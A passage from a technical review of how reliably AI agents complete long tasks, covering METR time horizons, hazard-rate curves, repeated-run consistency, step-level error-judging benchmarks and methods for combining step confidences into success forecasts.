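Estimates of k differ. Ord's estimates cluster around 0.6, while Zhao quotes Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. At k = 0.9, an agent would succeed 27% of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon, which is hardly distinguishable from the 25% that a constant hazard would give.

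If a falling hazard rate applied within a run, it would change how a success forecast should move as the run progresses. Suppose a task is twice as long as the agent's horizon, and the agent somehow knows at the halfway point that it has made no fatal mistake. Its forecast should have risen from 25% to 50% if the hazard is constant, or from 35% to 70% if the hazard falls with k = 0.6.

### The 99% horizon

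For much practical work, a 50% chance of success is useless, and what matters is the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Estimates of that length from the same data vary widely depending on the curve used. The next table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR's curve is log-logistic, meaning that it is logistic in the logarithm of time. Its β is chosen so that it is as steep at 12 hours as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

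| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 16 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds | 2 min 52 s |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 0.8 seconds | 11 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are close together at 80%, where METR has plenty of data. At 99% the log-logistic horizon is nearly 5 times as long as the Weibull horizon, and at 99.9% it is 13 times as long. The gap can be larger when the curves are fitted separately to the same results, because they needn't be equally steep in the middle, and Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99%. He reports that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but he would slightly favour the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

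METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty checking program, for example, no agent can score above 99%. Running the existing tasks more times would not help much. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends look alike. That may be right, but the growth rate doesn't show whether today's 99% horizon is ten minutes or less than one minute.

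### Why a mixture of tasks gives the same curve

METR's data record only whether each run passed or failed at the end, whereas a medical survival study records when each patient died. The hazard rate at the second hour therefore comes from comparing one-hour tasks with different, longer tasks, rather than from observing agents that get through the first hour of a task and fail in the second.

The hazard rate can therefore appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a constant 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 5% chance. For tasks of 100 steps, the agent completes 90% of the easy ones and 0.6% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. For tasks of 200 steps, it completes 82% of the easy ones and practically none of the hard ones, or 41% overall. If all tasks carried the same constant risk,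 doubling the length would cut the success rate from 46% to 21%. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to the 46% and 41% success rates would get a k of 0.18 and might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes far more reliable during a run.

The apparent improvement occurs because runs on harder tasks tend to fail sooner. The average risk of failure per step is 2.55% at the start. After 100 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and their average risk is 0.13%.

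Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that because of it, we can't infer what happens inside a task from METR's curve. Any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, provided the rates differ enough between tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results, k was 0.53, lower than the values that had convinced Ord.

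The curve can't rule out rising hazards either. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task k of β or higher, given the right mix of task difficulties. If β is 0.8, the risk within each task could be falling slightly (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). All three would produce identical success rates at every length, so a larger sample wouldn't distinguish them.

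The same objection applies to the difference between humans and agents. METR's human results pool many people with different skills, whereas each agent's results come from one model. Mixing strong and weak performers lowers the fitted k just as mixing easy and hard tasks does, so the pooling might partly explain the human value of 0.37. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people's reliability increases more than agents' does as they work through a task.

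A mixture of easy and hard tasks affects forecasts differently from a falling hazard. In the example above, an agent that cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones should start a 200-step task with a forecast of 41%. If it knows after 100 steps that it has made no fatal error, it should raise the forecast to 90%, because the task is almost certainly easy. An agent that recognised an easy task from the start would begin at 82% and also reach 90%. Most of the first agent's gain in confidence therefore comes from learning that the task is easy, which an agent good at reading task descriptions could have known before taking a step.

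### What repeated runs add

METR runs each task several times, so we can check the mixture explanation. If some tasks of the same length are easy and others are hard, an agent's runs of any one task should tend to have the same outcome, whereas if those tasks all had the same success rate, its successes and failures would be spread evenly across them.

METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern in the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. A model's runs on a given task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and success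 rates followed a fitted curve.

This greatly affects the chance of repeated success. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, so its average over all tasks near its horizon is 50%.

| | If every task had a 50% success rate | If tasks divide into thirds |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Eight runs in a row all succeed | 0.4% | 33% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 99.6% | 67% |
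| A second run succeeds after a first success | 50% | 83% |
| A second run succeeds after a first failure | 50% | 17% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the split. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all six runs 53% of the time. GPT-5 would probably sometimes fail some of the tasks it "always" solves, which would lower the 33%. But that figure would have to fall very far to approach 0.4%.

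Someone who wants the same job done reliably every day should test the agent on that job, because the success rate for jobs of that length is a poor guide to how the agent will do on a particular one. Retrying after a failure also helps less than one would expect from the average success rate, since many failures are on tasks the agent cannot do at all.

Zhao uses repeated runs to estimate what happens to the hazard rate inside a task. Suppose the total risk in a task of length t is Z × (t/s)^k, where Z is higher for tasks that are hard for their length, s sets the unit of time, and k describes how risk builds up within the task. The chance that one run succeeds is

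e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

and the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. A single run would face the same doubled risk if the task were 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, k is 1, so asking for two successes should lower the success rate by exactly as much as doubling the length of the tasks. This holds however the difficulties are mixed, because it holds for each task separately.

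Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 implies that requiring two successes instead of one is equivalent to making the tasks about 23% longer on METR's original suite and 36% longer on the enlarged suite, much less than the doubling expected under a constant hazard. Zhao also cites a separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, averaged over models. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

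Under Zhao's assumptions, an effect this small means that k is above 1 and the risk rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. None of Zhao's main tests favoured a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the 95% intervals excluded a constant hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times so that shared technical faults couldn't make them agree. The evidence from the enlarged suite was weaker. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs launched at different times, and the intervals excluded a constant hazard for three of those five. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times and used all pairs of runs, the intervals didn't exclude a constant hazard for any of the ten.

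The bigger problem is that interpreting k as something that happens during a run assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours. This assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. A high k could equally mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, so that as tasks get longer, the agent goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing. In that case, a failure could come from an ability the agent lacked from the start. Zhao considers both readings consistent with the data and proposes running agents repeatedly on tasks cut off at several lengths. The running-sum and record-keeping experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval are closer to this design because they track errors through a single long task, but their tasks are very artificial.

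### Human time and difficulty for an agent

A horizon also depends on how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for an agent. Suppose every step has the same chance of error, tasks of the same length are equally hard, and each tenfold increase in human time requires only four times as many steps from the agent. The success rate plotted against human time would then follow a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. This is a third way to get Hamilton's result, besides falling hazards and differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

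METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces, which could bend to fit the data but never turn downwards. In one of their two statistical models, they also gave each task its own difficulty, estimated from the results of all the AI models that attempted it.

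The fitted curve was mostly close to a straight line but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for agents than two-minute ones. Increasing an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's plot.

To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted each model on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both of their models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, which were four scores, including the Brier score, each calculated with three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new horizon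 estimates for some of these AI models fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

The flat stretch is also a reason not to read the curve as showing when agents fail during a run. If it did show that, agents would fail often in the first two minutes of a task, hardly ever from then until minute 30, and then often again, and it is hard to think of a mechanism that would cause this. A simpler explanation is that the 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's suite happen to be about equally hard for AI models.

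Nguyen and Fithian warn that the straight line may not continue beyond the present range of tasks, and that the next, longer set could contain another flat or steep stretch. They also scored each AI model on a plain scale of ability, with no reference to human time, and found that these scores could be rescaled to match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The match was closer than that of the horizons from their own improved model. METR's plot may therefore rank AI models well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

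### What a horizon can forecast

A time horizon predicts an average success rate. If GPT-5 attempts a hundred different tasks that resemble METR's and take an expert about two and a quarter hours each, it should complete around fifty. This is useful for planning a large batch of work, and it gives a base rate to compare with an agent's own forecasts.

A base rate from METR's tasks will often be too high for other kinds of work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so its professionals start with no more background than the agent, whereas people in most jobs rely on earlier conversations and on already knowing the code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported a similar gap between its models' results on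 METR's original tasks and on real work that its employees assigned.

A horizon is a poor guide to whether a single run will succeed. It gives every task of that length the same 50% chance, so its forecasts score 0.5 for discrimination (AUROC) and 0.25 on the Brier score, no better than tossing a coin. In the simplified version of GPT-5's results, someone who knew which third each task belonged to could forecast 100% for the tasks the model always solves, 0% for those it never solves and 50% for the rest. Those forecasts would have an AUROC of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.08, without using any information from the steps of a run.

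An agent facing a new task has no record of earlier runs, so it can't look up which third the task is in. If it can infer this from the description or its first few steps, it can forecast success far better than it could from task length. For tasks with mixed results, knowing the third only supports a forecast of 50%, and a better forecast has to use something that differs between runs of the same task.

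## How well models judge single steps

Two runs of the same task differ in the steps the agent took, so one way to forecast whether a run will finish the task is to look for bad steps. This works only if a model can tell good steps from bad ones.

### Labelling every step

Fan and colleagues used AgentProcessBench to test how well models judge single steps. They had 20 models read each of the 1,000 runs from start to finish and label every step as helpful, neutral or harmful, using the same rules as the human experts. The runs came from five agents built on Qwen3, DeepSeek and GPT-5 models, so the test mainly measures how well models judge another model's work. Three of the 20 models had also produced some of the runs, but the published scores don't separate their judgments of their own runs from the rest.

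The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps. GPT-5.2 with reasoning agreed on 71.0%, and the best of the open Qwen3 and Llama models on 68.5%. By the paper's counts, about 63% of all steps were helpful, so a judge that called every step helpful would have scored about 63%, and several small models did worse. A second group of annotators relabelled 100 runs without the model-written notes that the first group had used, and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, slightly more often than the best judge did.

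Judges were worse at finding where a run first went wrong. Gemini 3 Flash picked the same first harmful step as the experts in 65.8% of runs, and the other models did so in 37.5% to 62.4%. These figures overstate how well the judges located errors, because a run with no harmful steps counted as a match if the judge marked none.

Accuracy also fell as runs got longer. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' step accuracy dropped by 3.8 to 13.5 points and their first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash lost much less accuracy with reasoning than without it. Most of these runs are short for agent work, averaging 3 to 16 steps depending on the benchmark and the outcome.

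The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely were biased towards labelling steps helpful and had the most trouble with neutral ones. Neutral steps are understandably hard to judge, since the value of a search may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. Judges also missed small factual errors in long texts and didn't flag it when agents repeated a failed action. Sometimes they marked correct steps as wrong because they read too much into a rule or invented a constraint that wasn't in the task.

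### Finding the step that spoiled a run

Rahman and colleagues gave six large models a harder test using TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs drawn from the data described earlier. The models had to identify the first mistake in each failed run or report that there was none. None of the six had produced the coding and terminal runs, so on those they were again judging other models' work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge on failed software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 was the best on failed terminal runs, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in 7.2% of software runs. Judges were often close. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software runs but was within three steps in 48.7%.

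When Rahman and colleagues tested how well models detect failed runs, the best judges had F1 scores of 69.9% on software tasks and 88.2% on terminal tasks. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. Flagging every run as failed would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, so the judges' scores support the researchers' conclusion less than they seem to. They conclude that telling whether a run failed is much easier than telling where.

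*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that are much longer, averaging 156 steps. The judge must find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was not repaired before the run ended. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the best of five existing methods found that step in 13.2% of runs, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1%. The paper's method summarises the run in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. The five existing methods did better on Who&When, an older set of 184 failures by teams of agents.

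| Failed runs | Average steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics, Rahman and colleagues | 12 | 63% (best of six judges) |
| Who&When, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 22 | 36% (best of five methods) |
| Software, Rahman and colleagues | 28 | 27% (best of six judges) |
| Terminal, Rahman and colleagues | 35 | 32% (best of six judges) |
| LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 156 | 13% (best of the same five methods), 24% (new method) |

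Scores are lower on longer runs, but the tasks, judges and labelling rules also differ, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. Some scores may also depend little on reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the first step, or always naming the last, is a strong strategy on every benchmark it examined, as long as the right rule is chosen for each benchmark. In one collection of failed agent runs, the labelled step came on average 98% of the way through.

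People don't agree on the faulty step either. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. They disagree partly because "the faulty step" has several meanings. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked three points in 1,184 failed terminal runs. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about step 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. A judge who picks step 16 may have read the run carefully but looked for the visible sign instead of the decisive error. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the error to a point before the step that humans had labelled decisive.

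### What a trained judge gains

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. Scout reads a finished run, reasons about each step in turn and labels it correct or incorrect. Its answer is the first step it labels incorrect.

The researchers trained Scout on 1,904 software and terminal runs with step labels. The labels came without explanations, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash, had it write the reasoning, and discarded any analysis whose verdicts didn't match the labels. Scout first learned to imitate the remaining analyses. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded the accurate ones.

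For a failed run, the main part of the reward was

(share of correct steps it accepted) × (share of wrong steps it caught)

In training Scout, 70% of the reward was for judging single steps and 30% was for the right verdict on the whole run. The step reward multiplied the share of correct steps Scout accepted by the share of incorrect steps it caught. Most steps are correct, so a judge that accepts every step is usually right. Multiplying the shares gives that judge a score of zero, whereas averaging them would give it 50%. On 258 runs kept out of training, Scout was better at locating the first mistake than much larger general-purpose models.

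To test whether this helps agents, the researchers took several finished attempts at each task and submitted the one Scout rated most likely to be correct.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
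| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks that were absent from Scout's training. The Terminal-Bench gain is large in percentage terms, but it amounts to seven or eight more tasks solved out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by about three tasks out of 500.

In these tests, Scout gave each finished attempt a single score, so the gains show that it can recognise a good run. They are only indirect evidence that knowing *where* a run failed is useful, because no agent went back and repaired a faulty step.

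Fan and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using eight attempts at each task from GAIA, a set of research questions. A judge either took the first attempt it considered successful or used its step labels to choose among all the attempts it considered successful. Using the step labels improved the results of all five judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning went from 56.6% to 64.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 56.6% to 58.5%. The percentages match a set of 53 tasks, so these would be gains of four tasks and one task. Taking the most common answer, without a judge, gave 49.1%.

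### Judging one's own steps

The judges in these studies had two advantages over an agent that rates its own steps during a run. They could see how the run continued, although Fan and colleagues instructed their judges to avoid hindsight, and they were mostly judging work that was not their own.

The cleanest test of the second advantage comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui planted the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, and checked whether the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is

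1 − (success when the error is the model's own) / (success when it is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when an error is its own instead of the user's. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models were often able to correct their own errors but didn't do so unprompted.

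However, these were planted errors in mathematics and simple reasoning. When Tsui presented models with their own natural, uncorrected mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Apparently, most of the errors that a model misses in its own work are ones it would also miss in someone else's.

Other comparisons disagree about how much authorship matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves, most strongly when they have just generated it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models approved their own answers about as often as they did when acting as outside judges. Seeing the reasoning behind an answer misled them in both roles. An agent rating its own step has just written the reasoning behind it, so both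 results are reasons to doubt its rating.

The nearest evidence for agents at work comes from Rahman and colleagues, who checked whether agents ever acknowledged their first mistake in their later reasoning. In 38.5% of flawed runs, the agent never did. When agents did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. But nobody had asked these agents to rate their steps, and they might have expressed more doubts if asked directly.

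### What makes a step correct?

All these scores are subject to Hathidara's objection that a task with many valid routes has no well-defined "correct step". Exploration can also look like a mistake. *AgentPRM* gives two examples from web browsing. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back and lose almost nothing. An agent trying to post a comment may have to leave the page to log in, a necessary step that takes it further from its target.

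The usual reply is to label a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. Write V(h_t) for the true chance of success after history h_t, which is what a success forecast tries to estimate. The label for step t is then

V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1))

To estimate V, researchers save the state of the environment after each step, restart the agent many times from each saved state, and count the successes. For example, if an agent fails to fix a bug in time-zone code, they might restart it 20 times after each step of the failed run.

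| Step | Continuations that succeed | Estimated chance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 of 20 | 60% | |
| 1. Opens a file that proves irrelevant | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0 |
| 2. Decides that the date parser is at fault | 4 of 20 | 20% | −40 points |
| 3. Edits the parser | 3 of 20 | 15% | −5 points |
| 4. Runs the tests, which fail | 3 of 20 | 15% | 0 |
| 5. Submits the edit anyway | 0 of 20 | 0% | −15 points |

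Opening the irrelevant file gets a label of zero, so the labels don't penalize exploration. The labels add up to −60 points, the agent's entire initial chance of success. Two thirds of that loss came from the wrong diagnosis in step 2, although someone reading the transcript might well blame step 3, the first bad edit, or step 4, where the failure becomes visible.

A cruder version, which *AgentPRM* describes as common in earlier work, gives a step the value 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Here it would give steps 1 to 4 the same value and miss the wrong diagnosis. The finer version needs a lot of computation. With 20 continuations, an estimate near 60% has a standard error of 11 points, so the difference between four successes and three could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real 5-point drop would take several hundred continuations both before and after the step.

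Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied this method to 47 failed software runs by an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, using about 331 continuations per run. They then had four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, name the first mistake in each run using Rahman and colleagues' instructions. The judges picked 95 different steps that the researchers could check. The estimated chance of success did not drop at 64 of these steps, and it dropped by 20 points or more at only four. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

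A human annotator flagged only one of the ten successful runs. But when the researchers checked ten steps that the annotator had blamed, the chance of success had not dropped at five of them either.

With 16 continuations on each side, a true drop of 10 points would look like no drop roughly a third of the time, so the study rules out large losses at most of the blamed steps but not small ones. About two thirds of the judges' labels were on runs in which the loss was spread over several steps. The largest drop in such a run may be only slightly larger than the next, so failing to name it is a forgivable mistake. Even so, a step that reads like an error often has little effect on how well this agent would do afterward. Similarly, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs.

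Labels from continuations describe only one agent with one budget, and a stronger model might easily recover from a position where Qwen3.6-27B always fails. The labels also require tasks with uncertain outcomes. Of the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues tried, the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none, and only 21 fell in the middle range that they used. Finally, researchers must be able to restore the environment exactly. Shen and colleagues did this for 74% of the runs they tried, in sealed software containers with no network access. The environment can't be restored this way once an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

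## Why accurate step estimates need not give an accurate task forecast

When a run succeeds only if every step is correct, multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give a badly wrong forecast of success, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means, for example, that exactly 98% of the steps it rates 98% likely to be correct are correct. This describes how often steps fail, but the outcome also depends on whether they fail in the same runs.

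A task might have two steps, each correct in half of all runs, and succeed only if both are correct. If both steps fail in the same runs, half of all runs succeed. If they fail independently, a quarter succeed. If exactly one fails in every run, none succeed. An agent that gives 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, but multiplying its estimates always gives 25%, which is the right forecast only when the steps fail independently.

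The range of possible success rates widens with more steps. Fifty judgements of 98% multiply to 36%. But all the errors could fall in the same 2% of runs, for instance because the agent misread the task and got every step wrong, and the other 98% of runs would then succeed. If every run instead contained exactly one error, equally likely to be at any step, each step would still be correct in 98% of runs, but no run would succeed. Mixing the two patterns can give any success rate in between. The one-error pattern is artificial, and real errors tend to cluster for the reasons given earlier, so multiplying the steps' true accuracies usually underestimates the chance of an error-free run.

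### When multiplying works

Lin and colleagues treat the problem formally. Let Y_t be 1 if step t is correct, and let s_t be the agent's judgement of that step. The step judgements are calibrated if

P(Y_t = 1 | s_t = p) = p

for every value p that the agent reports. A success forecast c_t is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | c_t = r) = r

where Y is the outcome of the whole run. Lin and colleagues require the second condition to hold at each step number separately, among the runs that get that far. To prove that the first condition doesn't imply the second, they use the two-step example, with a single coin toss deciding both steps.

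For two steps with accuracies p_1 and p_2, the chance that both are correct is

p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. For two 50% steps this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which runs from 0 to 0.5.

Multiplication gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on a clean record. Let q_k be the chance that step k is correct given that all the earlier steps were. Then the chance R of an error-free run is exactly

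R = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

however the errors are related. In the coin example, the second step's q is 100%, 50% or 0%, and multiplying it by the first step's 50% gives the right result each time. The trouble is that an agent rarely knows whether its record is clean, so its step judgements estimate something closer to p_k, the accuracy of step k across all runs.

The gap between the two probabilities is

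q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_(k−1)) / R_(k−1))

Here R_(k−1) is the share of runs with no error before step k, and ρ_k is the correlation between getting step k right and having made no earlier error. Suppose steps are 98% accurate overall, half of all runs are still error-free, and the correlation is only 0.1. In the error-free runs, the next step is then correct 99.4% of the time, 1.4 points above the overall rate, so the error rate is 0.6% instead of 2%.

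Lin and colleagues prove that the product of the accuracies p_k differs from R by at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps. This bound is useful for short runs, but for a typical 20-step run it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and so provides no information.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct step. If a step counted as correct only when the run could still succeed afterwards, the 0% case would disappear, because a first step that made the second certain to fail would count as wrong. Lin and colleagues' claim that this convention removes the problem seems too strong, because in the 50% case both steps still succeed together on heads, 50% is still a calibrated estimate for each, and the product is still 25%. Judging whether a run can still succeed is also no easier than forecasting its outcome.

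### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

In practice, agents' confidence in their steps is not calibrated. Overconfidence makes the product of the step confidences too high as a task forecast, while errors that cluster in the same runs make it too low. Lin and colleagues measured both effects.

In the first experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K (mathematics) or TriviaQA (trivia), and a chain counted as successful only if all four answers were right. The calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product of the four confidences. Errors were noticeably correlated in only one of the four set-ups, where the model worked through mathematics problems in a single conversation. Even there, overconfidence in single answers distorted the product by 0.47, while correlation distorted it by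 only 0.05. A formula fitted to past chains removed most of the error using the same four confidences, without modelling the correlation.

The correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The simulator's built-in planner can calculate how many actions remain before the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number, and let each run continue for up to 50 steps. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs that got that far had made no wrong step. At 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

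The correlation between steps depended heavily on what counted as a correct step. Among repeated runs of the same game, which keep the difficulty fixed, the correlation between a correct step and a clean record was 0.04 when a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, and 0.40 when it had to make progress.

An agent can also avoid every wrong step and still fail because it runs out of time. Judging by the paper's figures, about 78% of the Qwen agent's runs without a wrong step succeeded, compared with 10% of the others. In about 60% of the runs with a wrong step, the planner's estimate recovered to where it had been before the first error, but by then the agent had usually used too many of its 50 steps to finish.

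### Combining step scores

Many methods rank runs instead of computing a probability of success. They combine each run's step scores into one number and test whether successful runs score higher. Changing how the scores are combined can reverse the ranking, as three invented runs show.

| Step confidences | Mean | Minimum | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at each of 4 steps | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
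| 99%, 99%, 60%, 99% | 89% | 60% | 99% | 58% |
| 97% at each of 20 steps | 97% | 97% | 97% | 54% |

The mean and the minimum are highest for the long run, the last step's confidence is highest for the run with one doubtful step, and the product is highest for the first run. Each rule depends on an assumption about how runs fail. The minimum suits tasks in which one bad step is fatal. The longer the run, the less a bad step lowers the mean. The last step works well if the agent has by then noticed whatever went wrong. The product falls as a run gets longer, even when the agent is confident in every step.

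SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, gives more weight to steps taken when the agent seems to be off course. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, compute the uncertainty of a run of N steps as

√((1/N) × Σ (W_i U_i)²)

where U_i is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from the token probabilities of its reasoning and action, and W_i is the weight. This is a weighted root mean square. Squaring makes large values count for more, so uncertainties of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a mean of 2 but a root mean square of 2.6.

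To set the weights, the researchers use a small language model to measure how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each action's result matches the action. A statistical model then uses these measurements to infer whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. Training the statistical model requires runs that people have labelled with these three states.

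Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on three sets of questions with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. Averaged over the nine pairings of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.65 for the plain mean, 0.67 for the unweighted root mean square and 0.74 for SAUP. Most of the gain came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, where the weights raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. On the other two sets, the weights added about 0.03. Weighting by the raw distances, which needs no human labels, did almost as well.

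UProp addresses uncertainty that a later step inherits. Suppose an agent must find the birthplace of a person whose name two people share. It picks one of them more or less at random, opens that person's page and copies the birthplace with complete confidence. The copying step looks certain, but the answer would have been different if the agent had picked the other person. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision y_2 that follows a decision y_1 into

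H(y_2) = H(y_2 | y_1) + I(y_2; y_1)

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one decision reveals about the other. In the example, the birthplace has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. Knowing which person the agent picked removes all of that uncertainty, so the whole bit is inherited from that choice.

Calculating this exactly would require exploring every path the agent could have taken. Duan and colleagues instead run the task ten times, sampling ten possible decisions at each step and continuing with one of them. They estimate the inherited part from how much the sampled decisions at earlier steps differ in wording. For a ten-step task, this takes about 1,000 model calls instead of ten.

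On a set of Linux tasks, UProp's average AUROC over five models was 0.77, against 0.75 for the best older measure averaged over the steps of the same samples. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Leaving out the inherited part of UProp lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07, so that part carries information. But it captures only uncertainty that shows up as variation between samples, so if the agent picks the wrong person all ten times, UProp measures no inherited uncertainty.

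### Tests on longer agent tasks

SAUP and UProp have done less well on the kind of work agents now do. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own method, RUPA, which links each step to the earlier steps it repeats, extends or responds to, and passes uncertainty along those links. In tests on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA with an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, the average AUROC was 0.56 for plain entropy, 0.59 for UProp, 0.60 for SAUP and 0.66 for RUPA. With Gemma4-26B, the scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.78, in the same order. Tracking how steps depend on each other seems to help, though the choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of method.

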